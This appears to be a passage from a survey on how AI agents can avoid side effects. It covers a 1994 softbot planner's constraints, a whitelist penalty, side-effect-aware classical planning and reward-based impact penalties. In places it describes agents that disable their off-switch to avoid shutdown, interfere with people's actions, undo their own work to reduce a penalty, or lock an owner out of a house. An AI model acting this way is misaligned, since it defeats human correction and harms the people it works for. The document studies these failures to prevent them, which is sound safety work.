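The symbol ∨ means "or", and f can be any file. The agent must not bring about a state in which a file is neither on tape nor on the disk. Formally, a plan ⟨A₁, …, Aₙ⟩ satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every step j and every way θ of filling in the variables in C:

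if W₀ ⊨ Cθ then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

W₀ describes the initial state, Wⱼ describes the state after the j-th action, and ⊨ means "implies". So whatever met the condition at the start must still meet it after every action.

This constraint forbids only new violations. In Weld and Etzioni's example, it requires that all of Gore's files be protected from other readers, but one is already readable when the agent starts. The agent must not expose any more files, but it doesn't have to protect that one.

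Dont-disturb constraints can never contradict each other. If nothing else changes the world, an agent that does nothing satisfies all of them, since whatever was true at the start stays true. Constraints that required conditions to hold over some period could conflict, and no algorithm could detect every such conflict.

Even dont-disturb(P(x)) and dont-disturb(¬P(x)) are compatible. Together they forbid the agent from changing whether P holds of any object. Weld and Etzioni write the pair as a single constraint, dont-disturb(P(x) ∧ ¬P(x)), which has this meaning only if the planner checks the two halves separately. If it checked the whole formula, the constraint would require nothing, because no object can initially satisfy both P(x) and ¬P(x).

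Consistent constraints guarantee only that doing nothing is allowed. They may still rule out every plan that reaches the goal. In that case the agent should refuse the request, because safety takes priority over orders, as in Asimov's laws.

The second type of constraint, restore, is for conditions that the agent may disturb while it works but should put right by the end. For example, restore(compressed(f)) tells the agent to recompress any file that it uncompressed. If G is the user's goal and Wₙ the final state, the definition is:

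if W₀ ⊨ Cθ then (Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ)

The second option in the brackets covers a user who asks for an uncompressed file. The initial state is again the reference point, so the agent does not have to clean up after anyone else.

Weld and Etzioni think the agent should carry out a command even if the only way to do so leaves one file uncompressed, since the user presumably cares more about the command than about tidiness. Such a plan fails the tidiness formula unless the goal itself calls for an uncompressed file, but the agent carries it out anyway.

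The choice of constraint determines whether the pothole robot can do the repair. Under dont-disturb(clear(road)), it can't, because it could never drive the steam roller onto the road. Under restore(clear(road)), it can, but if it has no way of removing the oil slick, it will fill the pothole and leave the oil. If the user would rather have the pothole than the oil, clear(road) has to be part of the goal.

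### The test and the four repairs

Weld and Etzioni's planner works backwards from the goal, adding actions that achieve whatever is still outstanding. Before it adds an action, it compares each of the action's effects E with each dont-disturb constraint C and computes violation(E, C), the conditions under which E would break C. For example, if the constraint is P ∨ Q and the effect makes P false, the result is ¬Q, because the constraint survives if Q is true. A result of "false" means that there is no conflict. Otherwise the planner has four options:

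1. Disavow. If E was already true in the initial state, the planner adds the action.
2. Confront. If E occurs only under some condition S, the planner adds the action along with a new subgoal, that S be false when the agent performs it. For instance, moving a file into a folder may overwrite an older file of the same name, so the planner first makes sure that the folder doesn't contain one.
3. Evade. The planner adds the action and arranges for the violation condition to be false afterwards.
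4. Refuse. The planner rejects the action and looks for another way to achieve the subgoal.

Suppose the softbot considers the Unix command `rm paper.tex`, which deletes that file. The effect is ¬isa(paper.tex, file), and the test returns ¬written-to-tape(paper.tex), so the deletion breaks the constraint if the file is not on tape. The planner can't disavow the effect, because paper.tex exists in the initial state. Nor can it confront the effect, because the command deletes the file unconditionally.

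That leaves evading or refusing. To evade, the planner must ensure that paper.tex is on tape after the deletion. Deleting the file from disk doesn't change what is on the tape, so the file must be on tape beforehand, which becomes a new subgoal. The planner adds an action that archives the file, and the plan becomes ⟨archive paper.tex, rm paper.tex⟩. Without a tape drive, it would have to free space another way or refuse the request.

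The test is fast. It takes time proportional to e × c, where e is the number of effects and c is the number of basic statements in the constraint once it is in a standard form. Refusing takes constant time, and disavowing takes time proportional to the size of the initial state. The effect on total planning time is harder to predict. Refusals leave fewer plans to consider, but the planner may have to search much deeper for a safe one, or may never stop. The test can also raise false alarms if the plan doesn't yet specify which file an action applies to. The agent stays safe, but it may miss a plan that would have worked.

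The disavow step, as Weld and Etzioni describe it, seems to contain a mistake. Suppose the user also wants a blank tape at the end. Erasing the tape makes written-to-tape(paper.tex) false, but it was already false in the initial state, before the softbot archived anything, so the planner disavows the effect. The resulting plan archives the file, deletes it from the disk and erases the tape, so paper.tex is gone. This violates their own definition, because paper.tex met the constraint at the start and doesn't at the end. The planner could avoid the mistake by checking whether the constraint was already violated at the start, rather than whether the effect already held. Their procedure for restore constraints does check this.

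### Cleaning up afterwards

The planner first finds a safe plan for the user's goal, ignoring restore constraints. It then checks the plan's actions against those constraints, using the same violation test. Where an effect would break a condition that held in the initial state, the planner adds a goal to restore that condition. Finally, it tries to extend the plan to meet these clean-up goals, and drops any that it can't achieve.

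Clean-up actions can also have side effects, so the planner tests them too. In Weld and Etzioni's example, cleaning a countertop drops crumbs on a clean floor. The planner can add an action to sweep the floor or have the agent catch the crumbs as they fall.

The procedure can fail if the first phase makes an unlucky choice. Suppose the laundry robot has a constraint to restore the hot water, and its action set includes a hot wash and a cold wash but no way to heat the tank. Either wash gets the shirt clean. If the first phase chooses the hot wash, the second phase can't refill the tank with hot water, so it drops that clean-up goal. The cold wash would have avoided the problem, but the planner settled on a wash before it considered clean-up. It could go back and reconsider the first phase, but this might mean searching every possible way of achieving the goal.

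Weld and Etzioni say that this problem did not arise in the cases they investigated. Their softbot could search old mail files for a message and recompress them without difficulty. One reason they suggest is that most actions in software and kitchens are reversible, partly because people have set these places up to be easy to tidy. They also conjecture that a planner can usually achieve clean-up goals in any order without undoing earlier ones. Under these conditions, the extra work grows only in proportion to the number of clean-up goals. But deleting the only copy of a file isn't reversible, so a restore constraint would not have saved the LaTeX files.

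Some irreversible changes are also a legitimate part of the job. An agent making an omelette has to break eggs, and the difficulty is specifying how many. Weld and Etzioni proposed a further constraint, min-consume, that would require the agent to use as little of a resource as possible. They left it undeveloped because finding the plan that uses the least may require examining every plan that reaches the goal, the same objection they had raised to utility functions.

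### An effect that the test can't see

The violation test examines the listed effects of an action, so it works only if the list is complete. Weld and Etzioni explicitly assume that each action's description lists its changes to every predicate it affects. They also exclude general rules that would let the planner derive indirect effects. For example, the description of moving block A off block B must state that B becomes clear, even though a rule could define "clear" as having nothing on top. They call this requirement unpalatable but standard in planning.

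Suppose the disk holds two irreplaceable files, a.tex and b.tex, and the softbot has to delete both to free enough space. Neither is on tape. The designer has listed only one effect of archiving a file f, written-to-tape(f). But the backup program always starts writing at the beginning of the tape, so each new archive destroys the previous one.

| Step | On tape according to the model | Actually on tape |
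|---|---|---|
| Archive a.tex | a.tex | a.tex |
| Delete a.tex | a.tex | a.tex |
| Archive b.tex | a.tex and b.tex | b.tex |
| Delete b.tex | a.tex and b.tex | b.tex |

The planner tests every action against the constraint. Each deletion threatens the constraint, so the planner archives the file first. The two archiving actions pass the test because their only listed effect is to put something on tape. The model therefore predicts a safe result, but archiving b.tex, which the softbot does only to keep that file safe, destroys the last copy of a.tex. Without the constraint, b.tex would have been lost too.

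Adding more constraints doesn't solve this problem, just as adding "sheets white" to the laundry robot's goal didn't save the sheets. The designer has to correct the description of archiving so that it includes the loss of the previous archive. A planner with a repaired disavow step would then reject the plan in the table. With one tape and no way to load another, it would keep one of the files or refuse the request.

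A constraint on the wrong condition can fail even when the action is described correctly. Suppose the softbot can also erase a file's contents but leave the file in place under the same name. This frees nearly as much disk space as deleting the file, and isa(paper.tex, file) stays true. The planner can therefore empty paper.tex without archiving it, even if the action's description lists the loss of the contents as an effect. The user cared about the contents but wrote a constraint on the file's existence. This is another case of Yudkowsky's nearest unblocked strategy, and the user could add a constraint on the contents once they had thought of it.

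### Listing the permitted changes

A designer who can't name every harmful change could try to name the acceptable ones instead. *Worrying about the Vase*, a 2018 essay by the AI safety researcher Alex Turner (writing as TurnTrout), proposed a whitelist of permitted changes, with a penalty for all others. The title refers to a standard example in which a robot has to move a box across a room and knocks over a vase in its path.

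The agent divides what it perceives into objects and keeps a probability for what each one is. When these probabilities change, it receives a penalty proportional to how much probability moved, unless the change is on the whitelist. Suppose it is 90 per cent confident that an object is a vase and 10 per cent confident that it is a pile of shards, and a collision reverses these figures. A probability of 0.8 has moved from "vase" to "shards", so the agent is penalised unless the whitelist permits breaking vases. Each entry permits a change in one direction only, so permission to turn shards into a vase doesn't cover breaking one.

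The whitelist can come from examples of acceptable behaviour, such as videos. In a more flexible version, the agent represents each object as a point in a space where similar objects lie close together, and the penalty depends on an observed change's distance from the nearest whitelisted change.

TurnTrout tested the idea in 100 randomly generated grid worlds, with simulated noise in the agent's ability to recognise objects. Agents earned a reward for reaching a goal square quickly, with no explicit penalty for breaking things. An ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 vases. The agent with a whitelist completed every level without a side effect, as long as the noise was moderate. This is encouraging, but the programmer had already divided everything in these worlds into objects of known types.

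He claims that an incomplete whitelist means "missed opportunities, but not unsafe behavior". Arbital's advice to approve strategies instead of prohibiting them follows the same reasoning, and one commenter pointed out that computer security follows a similar principle. An agent could miss fewer opportunities if it noticed that one unlisted change was blocking many good plans and asked permission to make it.

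### Whether an incomplete whitelist is safe

Even when the agent recognises every change, the missing whitelist entry protects the vase only if the designer has set the penalty high enough. TurnTrout's whitelist imposes a penalty, whereas dont-disturb is an absolute prohibition. He counts this as an advantage, because the agent can still act when no perfect outcome is available and can accept an unknown effect in return for a large reward. But if the agent loses 10 points for breaking the vase and 15 for taking the detour around it, it will break the vase.

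A more serious difficulty is that the agent is penalized for unlisted changes even when somebody else makes them. TurnTrout calls an agent "clingy" if it avoids certain effects itself and also stops other people from causing them, and he admits that whitelisted agents are clingy. If the designers forget to list the change from an apple to an apple core, the agent has a reason to stop people from eating apples. He suggests that the agent might best avoid penalties by putting the relevant objects into some kind of protected stasis.

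I think clinginess refutes the claim as he states it. Each entry missing from the whitelist gives the agent a reason to interfere with people, which is unsafe if the agent is powerful enough to do so. Abram, a commenter, considered this the most damning objection. He argued that adding a safeguard to an AI that already has the right goals should not make those goals wrong, as whitelisting does.

Another commenter suggested penalising only changes that would not have happened if the agent had done nothing. This would let people eat their apples. But TurnTrout replied that it would still penalise people's reactions to the agent. If a robot clears the kitchen table and someone decides to cook there, the robot has a reason to stop them, because they would not have cooked if it had left the table alone.

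The 1994 planner avoids this problem because its designers assumed that the agent was the only cause of change. Weld and Etzioni considered letting users extend the constraints to other people's actions, so that the agent would clean up after them or try to stop them from doing something unsafe. They expected users to find this extremely annoying, and noted that the agent might start tidying while somebody was still working. An agent using the basic whitelist interferes in this way by default, whereas theirs would do so only if the user requested it.

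Abram pointed out that the timing of the penalty also causes problems. If the agent is penalized only for immediate effects, it has no reason to avoid making vases fall over after it has finished. If it is also penalized for later effects, it has a reason to cancel the consequences of its own success. For example, it might cure a patient's disease and then kill the patient, because a living patient would cause many unlisted changes.

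A whitelist entry that is too broad can also do harm. One commenter asked how an agent that sees somebody paint a red tile blue should learn that other colours are fine too, but not that it may switch traffic lights however it likes. TurnTrout conceded that he didn't expect whitelists to generalise well in such cases. He also holds that if we accept changes from a to b and from b to c, we should accept the change from a to c over time. This looks doubtful for files. A user might reasonably permit the softbot to compress documents and, separately, to delete old compressed logs. If the whitelist records these as "document to compressed file" and "compressed file to nothing", the softbot can compress paper.tex and then delete the compressed file without penalty.

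Another objection was that some orders, such as "make money", inevitably have many side effects. An agent that could tell the good ones from the bad would need a detailed model of the user's values, and would then not need a whitelist. TurnTrout replied that designers may not know whether an agent has learned their values correctly, so they may want a whitelist as well, just as they may want an off switch.

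### Changes outside the agent's categories

The whitelist covers only changes that the agent can recognise. TurnTrout assumes that the agent's categories describe the vast majority of bad side effects, at least indirectly, and that these categories stay the same, but he does not claim that these assumptions hold. If the agent comes to see a floor as a collection of separate tiles, it may no longer count removing them as breaking up the floor. Slow changes can also escape the penalty, because the agent may mistake them for noise in its sensors.

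His clearest example is a robot that passes powerful magnets over a hard drive. The drive is still a hard drive, so the agent receives no penalty, even though every file on it may be gone. A whitelist of changes to physical objects would not have protected the softbot's LaTeX files, however short the list, because its categories didn't include the information stored on a drive. By 2019 he had come to think the whole approach was mistaken. In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, he wrote that talking about side effects requires both a goal and a way of dividing the world into effects, and that accounting for impact like this "misses the point".

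Suppose instead that the agent has the right categories but its description of an action omits an effect, as with the tape. If the agent calculates the penalty from its predictions, the whitelist does no better than dont-disturb. The agent predicts that archiving b.tex will leave a.tex unchanged, so it expects no penalty. *Best reasons for pessimism about impact measures* raises the possibility that impact measures in general will miss important actions if the agent can't predict at nearly a human level.

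A learning agent can do better because it is penalized for changes it observes, even ones it didn't expect. If it accidentally breaks a vase, it can learn to take another route. The four repairs can't do this, since they compare constraints only with descriptions. But the agent has to cause the damage at least once to learn from it, and TurnTrout says that whitelisting doesn't attempt to make the learning process safe. That may be acceptable for vases in a simulated room. In the tape example, the softbot would have to read the tape again to discover that a.tex was missing, and by then there would be no copy left.

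## The truck that spills oil: minimising side effects without naming them

The softbot's dont-disturb constraints and TurnTrout's whitelist both require someone to name the relevant conditions or changes in advance. A designer who doubts that this is possible could instead have the planner change as little as possible, or leave other agents as many options as possible. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) describes how to do both in classical planning, with a truck that leaks oil as its main example.

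### The beaver, the raccoon and the factory

A robot truck, a beaver and a raccoon share a grid with walls between some of the cells. The truck's goal is to reach a factory, but it leaves oil in every cell it touches, and no animal can enter an oily cell. The beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and the raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. The truck can clean up to three cells.

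The action descriptions in this model are accurate, so a planner can predict where all the oil will be. But the stated goal concerns only the factory, so the planner has no reason to clean anything. If the truck drives straight to the factory, the oil blocks both animals from going anywhere.

Klassen and colleagues compare the state before the plan, s₀, with the state after it, s, and define three kinds of side effect:

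- A fluent side effect is a change that the goal didn't ask for. It occurs if a fluent outside the goal goes from false to true, or if any fluent goes from true to false.
- A goal side effect is a lost option. It occurs if another agent could have reached some goal from s₀, using its own actions, but can't reach it from s.
- A policy side effect is a spoiled routine. It occurs if an agent's existing policy would have reached its goal from s₀ but won't from s, even if a different policy would.

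To score goal side effects, the designer supplies a set H of pairs, each consisting of a possible goal g and an agent i that might pursue it, and gives each pair a weight w. The score of a plan is:

Σ w(g, i) × [agent i can't reach g from s]

The sum covers every pair in H, and the square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. The score for policy side effects has the same form, with policies in place of agents. Here are the scores when every weight is 1:

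| What the animal wants | Goal after the direct route | Goal after the route with cleaning | Animal's original plan after the route with cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver to the tree | Blocked | Reachable | Works |
| Beaver to the wood | Blocked | Blocked | Fails |
| Raccoon to the fountain | Blocked | Reachable by another path | Fails |
| Score | 3 | 1 | 2 |

A plan that blocks a goal also defeats every policy for reaching it, but the raccoon's case shows that a plan can defeat a policy without blocking the goal. The difference matters if the raccoon doesn't know about the other path, because the definition counts a goal as reachable if any sequence of the agent's actions would get it there, however unlikely the agent is to think of it.

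Klassen and McIlraith (2021), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Preliminary Report)*, show that cleaning a different set of cells on the same route would let the beaver reach both the tree and the wood but leave the raccoon trapped. That plan also has a goal score of 1, because the score counts blocked goals regardless of which animal loses them. It therefore ties with a plan that leaves each animal a reachable goal. Doubling the weight on the fountain would break the tie in the raccoon's favour. If the truck could clean four cells, it could keep all three goals reachable.

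The weights can represent how likely each goal is to come next, or how important it is to keep an option open even if nobody is expected to use it. Either way, the designer has to list the goals other agents might have instead of the harmful changes. Klassen and colleagues note that H could include every possible goal, but with just 20 fluents, more than a million sets of fluents could serve as goals. They also warn that a robot protecting the goals in H might disrupt goals outside it even more than it otherwise would. For instance, if the designer forgot the fountain, the truck would have no reason to do any of its cleaning for the raccoon.

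All three definitions apply only to the state when the truck stops, and assume that the other agents act afterwards. The report compares this to flatmates who use a kitchen one after another. The definitions miss an example from its preliminary version, in which someone goes out for groceries, leaves the front door open and locks it on returning. Adding up the changes in every state along the way would count the open door, much as a maintenance goal would have protected the person in the shower during the hot wash.

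### Turning side effects into costs

Klassen and colleagues did not need a new planner. Existing planners can already minimise the total cost of a plan's actions, so they rewrote, or compiled, the problem to make side effects cost something. For fluent side effects, the compilation works like this:

1. The original actions cost nothing, but the planner can use them only until it declares that it has finished.
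2. A new action called "end" makes this declaration. Its precondition is the original goal.
3. Every fluent outside the goal gets two new actions, which become available after "end". One is a tick, which is free and requires the fluent to have its starting value. The other is a cross, which costs 1 and requires the value to have changed.
4. The new goal requires a tick or a cross for every such fluent.

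The plan with the lowest penalty is therefore the one with the fewest fluent side effects. Suppose the laundry robot's goal is {shirt clean} and its action set includes both a hot wash and a cold one. After a hot wash, the planner has to put crosses against "shirt dirty" and "hot water in tank", for a penalty of 2. After a cold wash, it needs only the cross against "shirt dirty", for a penalty of 1, so it chooses the cold wash even though the goal doesn't mention hot water.

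"Shirt dirty" has a cross against it because the model has separate fluents for clean and dirty, and only "shirt clean" is in the goal. Klassen and McIlraith call a side effect necessary if every plan that achieves the goal causes it. Necessary side effects add the same amount to the cost of every such plan, so they don't affect which plan has the lowest cost.

Because the original actions carry no penalty, the planner will add any number of them to avoid a single side effect. A truck following such a plan would drive around the whole grid to leave one fluent unchanged, if driving itself changed nothing else.

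Like the monitor for Shakey, the compilation for policy side effects works backwards from the goal of each animal's plan to find what must be true for the remaining steps to succeed. For the raccoon, this includes every cell on its path being free of oil. The planner can use a tick for the raccoon without penalty if that condition holds when the truck stops, or if the raccoon can already carry on from a later step. Otherwise it has to use a cross, which adds a penalty equal to the weight on that pair.

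Goal side effects are harder, because the planner has to find out whether each animal can reach its goal. Once the truck is at the factory, a special action stores a copy of every fluent. The planner then acts as one animal and tries to reach that animal's goal. It records a tick or a cross, restores the stored state and moves on to the next pair in H. In effect, it solves one planning problem for the truck and another for each possible goal.

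### What the experiments found

Klassen and colleagues tested these methods on the truck problem and on 11 problems adapted from three standard International Planning Competition domains (zenotravel, floortile and storage). They chose domains in which agents could seriously interfere with each other. They used the Fast Downward planner in its LM-Cut configuration for most problems. The goal-preserving problems needed the LAMA configuration because their actions have conditional effects, so comparing run times across methods also partly compares the two configurations.

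The table gives the results for the truck and for one floortile problem. A dash marks a score that they did not report.

| Problem and method | Fluents changed | Policies defeated | Goals blocked | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck, ordinary planning | 17 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 s |
| Truck, fewest fluents changed | 13 | 3 | 3 | 20.2 s |
| Truck, fewest policies defeated | – | 1 | – | 6.5 s |
| Truck, fewest goals blocked | – | – | 1 | 38.0 s |
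| Floortile-a, ordinary planning | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0.5 s |
| Floortile-a, fewest fluents changed | 2 | 3 | 1 | 16.9 s |
| Floortile-a, fewest policies defeated | – | 0 | – | 9.2 s |
| Floortile-a, fewest goals blocked | – | – | 0 | 56.4 s |

Changing fewer fluents did not help the animals, because the count treats all oily cells alike. Cleaning a cell that no animal needs reduces it just as much as cleaning one on the way to the fountain. On the floortile problem, the plan with the fewest changes blocked one of the other agents' goals that the ordinary plan had left open. Minimising changes worked better on some other problems. In the storage problem with the most side effects, it reduced the number of blocked goals from two to none.

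Plans made to protect goals blocked none of them, except in the truck problem. The ordinary plans had also blocked no goals in seven of the 12 problems, so there was room for improvement in only five. Klassen and colleagues are also cautious about the quality of the plans, because it depends so much on the domain.

The extra planning took at least ten times as long as ordinary planning. The time also grew with the number of objects irrelevant to the task. When the researchers added two irrelevant duplicates of every object in a storage problem, the time to compile the fluent version rose from 0.9 to 49.8 seconds, and the time to plan from 7.0 to 163.5 seconds. They suggest that a less naive implementation could reduce these times.

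### The naive penalty and its baseline

Most of the work on this problem comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) describe the simplest proposal, which they call "very naive". The designer subtracts from the reward a penalty, d(sᵢ, s₀), for the distance between the present state and the initial one. They point out that the agent will then resist changes from any source, including natural processes and people's actions. TurnTrout's whitelist later made agents clingy in the same way.

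This fault hardly shows in the truck problem, because classical planning assumes that nothing changes unless the agent acts. In a world with other causes of change, a designer has to choose a baseline state to compare with the present one. Amodei and colleagues suggested comparing what happens under the agent's policy with what would have happened if the agent had stayed passive. They also saw a difficulty with this, since suddenly doing nothing is far from passive for an agent carrying a heavy box.

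The distance also depends on how the designer describes the state. Amodei and colleagues ask whether a spinning fan is a constant environment or a constantly changing one, and the answer depends on whether the description records the position of the blades. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, raises the same concern about measuring distance with a large number of chosen variables. Fluent side effects have this problem too. If a designer divided each cell of the truck's grid into quarters, a truck that oiled all four quarters would cause four times as many changes without spilling any more oil.

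### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measured how much the agent had reduced its ability to get to other states. They define the reachability of state y from state x as:

R(x; y) = max over policies of the expected value of γ_rᴺ

N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, and γ_r is a discount of at most 1. If γ_r is 1, then in a world without chance R is 1 when the agent can get to y at all and 0 when it can't. A smaller γ_r gives less credit for states that take longer to reach. The penalty compares the current state s with the baseline state s′ across the whole set of states S:

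d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over every state x in S. Only losses count, because the max turns any gain into zero. The agent's reward at each step is its reward for the task minus β × d, where the designer chooses β. An agent that gets a large reward for making an omelette will therefore still break the eggs, but it won't walk into a vase to save a few steps.

Krakovna and colleagues tried three baselines in small grid worlds. In one world, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. With the starting state as the baseline, the agent took the dish off the belt so that nobody could eat it, because eating the sushi would have made the starting state unreachable.

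The next baseline tried was the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted. This stopped the interference but caused another problem, called offsetting. The agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counted as a deviation from the baseline, and the agent put the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward.

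The third baseline, stepwise inaction, compares the result of each action with the result of doing nothing at that step only. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing keeps it safe, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. To catch delayed effects, such as a vase that breaks two steps after somebody puts it on a belt, the comparison includes what would happen later in each case if the agent then did nothing.

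A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent could return to the baseline state, failed in a further test. The agent had to move a box out of its way, and could either push it permanently into a corner or take a slightly longer route and push it somewhere recoverable. Both pushes made the exact baseline state unreachable, so both received the maximum penalty and the agent took the shorter route. Relative reachability penalised the corner push more because it made many more states unreachable. Combined with the stepwise baseline, relative reachability avoided all three kinds of bad behaviour.

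For each penalty and each environment, Krakovna and colleagues chose the β that gave the best average performance according to the designer's true preferences. This favoured the penalties, and a designer who could measure those preferences would have less need of one. The results therefore show what each penalty can achieve when well tuned, and the bad combinations fail even then. The exact method also compares every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues say is not feasible beyond grid worlds.

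### Attainable utility preservation

Reachability gives every state equal importance. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with a set of auxiliary reward functions, which stand in for other things that somebody might want the agent to do. (This is the same Turner who had proposed the whitelist a year earlier.) For each auxiliary reward Rᵢ, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most the agent can expect to earn from it in the long run after taking action a in state s. Let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. Then:

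Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

The baseline is stepwise inaction, and λ sets how cautious the agent is. The vertical bars mean that gains in ability are penalised as much as losses. Turner and colleagues included gains so that an agent can't avoid correction without a penalty. An agent that disables its off-switch gains the ability to earn many rewards that it couldn't earn if someone switched it off. Krakovna and colleagues found the same pattern with the never-acted baseline, where agents disabled an off-switch if the penalty covered only losses and left it alone if the penalty covered gains too. They add that penalising gains can also hinder an agent from making improvements.

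Surprisingly, the auxiliary rewards didn't need to be related to what the designer wanted. Turner and colleagues generated them at random and tested a learning agent in five grid worlds, with side effects such as pushing a crate into a corner or bumping into a person. Five random reward functions were enough to produce cautious behaviour. Turner and colleagues' explanation is that the ability to achieve one goal is usually linked to the ability to achieve others. Breaking a vase, for example, interferes with every goal that involves vases.

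The learning version failed the off-switch test because the penalty measured only a single step. Disabling the switch made little difference in that step, and the shutdown it prevented came later. When the tuning parameter λ was above 1, the agent never finished its task in worlds where reaching the goal ended the episode, because ending the episode removed all its other options.

These results come from small simulated worlds several years ago, but researchers still use the idea. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes attainable utility preservation as a way to encourage conservative, reversible behaviour when the designer may have got the reward wrong. It replaces the Q-values with arbitrary scoring functions. Earlier work left the designer to choose λ, but this method adjusts it while the system runs, using conformal methods, which are statistical techniques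 for controlling error rates. The result is a guarantee about the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. The guarantee presumably covers only outcomes that the system's feedback identifies as undesirable, and a low long-run rate still allows some of them, which is a serious problem if one is permanent.

### What happens if we delete the cleaning action

Both penalties depend on the action set because they are calculated from the best the agent could do with its listed actions. A small version of the truck's world shows how much this matters.

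Suppose the truck is parked at a depot, with one clean cell between it and the factory. Driving across in either direction leaves oil in the cell. The state records whether the truck is at the depot or the factory and whether the cell is clean or oily, so there are four states. In one model, the truck can clean the cell from either side, any number of times. In the other, the designer left this action out.

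With no discount, relative reachability penalises driving across only in the model without cleaning. In that model, a truck that stays at the depot can still reach three of the four states: "depot, clean" (its present state), "factory, oily" and "depot, oily". After driving across, it can reach only the two oily ones. It has lost "depot, clean", so the penalty is 1/4. In the model with cleaning, the truck can get from any state to any other, so the penalty is zero.

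For attainable utility, suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step at which the cell is clean, with Turner and colleagues' discount of 0.996 per step. If the truck stays put, it can earn 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. If it drives across and can't clean, it earns 1 when it sets off and nothing afterwards, so the penalty is 249. If it can clean straight away, it loses the reward for just one step, so the penalty is 0.996.

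| Model | Relative reachability penalty | Attainable utility penalty, divided by scale |
|---|---|---|
| Without cleaning | 0.25 | 0.996 |
| With cleaning | 0 | 0.004 |

The oil and the drive are the same in both models, but adding a cleaning action to the list means the spill no longer counts as irreversible damage. The truck then receives almost no penalty for driving off and leaving the oil, because it could have cleaned the cell.

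If the real truck can clean up oil but the model omits that action, the truck will be too cautious and may refuse a useful job. It is more dangerous for the model to list a cleaning action that doesn't work on this kind of oil, because the truck will then treat permanent damage as temporary.

Klassen and colleagues' scores respond differently because they depend on the state in which the truck leaves the world. A truck that could have cleaned but didn't gets no credit. If we delete cleaning from the original grid, the direct route still blocks all three animal goals, but the plan that blocks only one is no longer available. If every remaining route blocked all three, the harm would look unavoidable, and the planner would rate the routes equally and choose between them without regard to the animals.

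These scores also depend on the other agents' action sets. If the real raccoon can climb over a wall and nobody listed that action, the planner may use up its cleaning on a path the raccoon doesn't need. But only a measure that includes other agents can capture certain harms. Klassen and colleagues describe a tall robot that puts something on a high shelf, where shorter agents can't reach it. A penalty based on the robot's own abilities would show no loss, because the robot can still reach it.

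Amodei and colleagues had discussed another measure, empowerment, that is even more sensitive to the list of actions. It measures how much information an agent's choice of actions carries about the future state. A button that cuts off power to a million houses counts as only one bit, because the agent can only press it or not. Turner and colleagues rejected empowerment partly because it depends too much on how the designer encodes the actions. Their own penalty is less sensitive to encoding but still requires doing nothing to be on the list and to be harmless. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing for a moment means a crash. Spilling coffee in the car would then go unpenalised, because the coffee would spill in the crash anyway.

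### Oil that the model can't represent

If we instead delete the fluent for oil, the small world has only two states, "depot" and "factory", and the truck can drive back and forth between them. Undiscounted relative reachability gives a penalty of zero, as it did when we added a perfect cleaning action. No auxiliary reward can depend on whether the cell is clean, because rewards are functions of the state. The compilation has no oil fluent to mark, and since nothing in the model now stops the animals, none of their goals appears blocked.

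Klassen and McIlraith acknowledge this limit. They write that if a goal doesn't mention keeping a vase intact, the language may also have no way to represent a broken vase. The same person usually writes both the goal and the language, and is likely to forget the same things in each.

The result is similar if the model includes a fluent but omits an action's effect on it. After a hot wash, the laundry robot's planner would still mark "sheets white" as satisfied. It chose the cold wash to save hot water, so any benefit to the sheets was accidental.

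### The house that nobody may enter

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) raises an objection to penalising impact in general. Suppose somebody asks an AI system to build a house while having little effect on anything else. Living in the house would affect the owner's life and career, and the local economy. The system could therefore get a lower penalty by building the house and then preventing the owner from entering it. The problem is worse for larger tasks, such as curing cancer, where the intended consequences are enormous.

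They suggest using causes to separate wanted effects from unwanted ones. Effects that follow from achieving the goal, such as the owner moving in, would be exempt. Stripping materials from the neighbours' houses would still count, because it happens on the way to the goal. They admit that this doesn't always match what people want. A later collapse caused by bad design would follow from building the house, but nobody wants it. Spending money on materials is acceptable, though it doesn't follow from the finished house. They would therefore also have the system ask its operator about possible effects. This works for effects that the system can predict and describe, and it takes up the operator's time.

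The stepwise baseline resolves part of the objection. Once the house is finished, doing nothing lets the owner move in, so the agent would change things by locking the door. But if the calculation includes future effects while the agent is still building, the owner's future life in the house counts against the agent, and a house without a door would score better. Turner and colleagues' penalty avoids some of this by measuring changes in what the agent can do rather than in the world. The owner's career then matters only if it affects the agent's own options.

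Goal side effects remove the incentive to keep the owner out, because a plan isn't penalised for opening up new options for other people, but they don't forbid keeping the owner out either. The definition protects only goals that an agent could have reached before the plan began. Unless the owner could have built the house alone, living in it wasn't one of those goals, so a robot that built the house and locked the door would cause no goal side effects.

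These difficulties arise because, as Amodei and colleagues point out, avoiding side effects is a proxy for avoiding harm to others, and a side effect that everyone likes doesn't need to be avoided. A measure of change can't separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones without information about what people want. The designer can supply that information through H or the weights, but this again means listing the things that matter.

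### Models learned from data

In almost every planning example so far, a human designer has written the model. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, 2022) warns that side effects may become a bigger problem as programs learn their models from data. When one person writes both the model and the goal, the two tend to match because the model contains little beyond what the task needs, but someone who writes a goal for a learned model may never have examined what the model contains.

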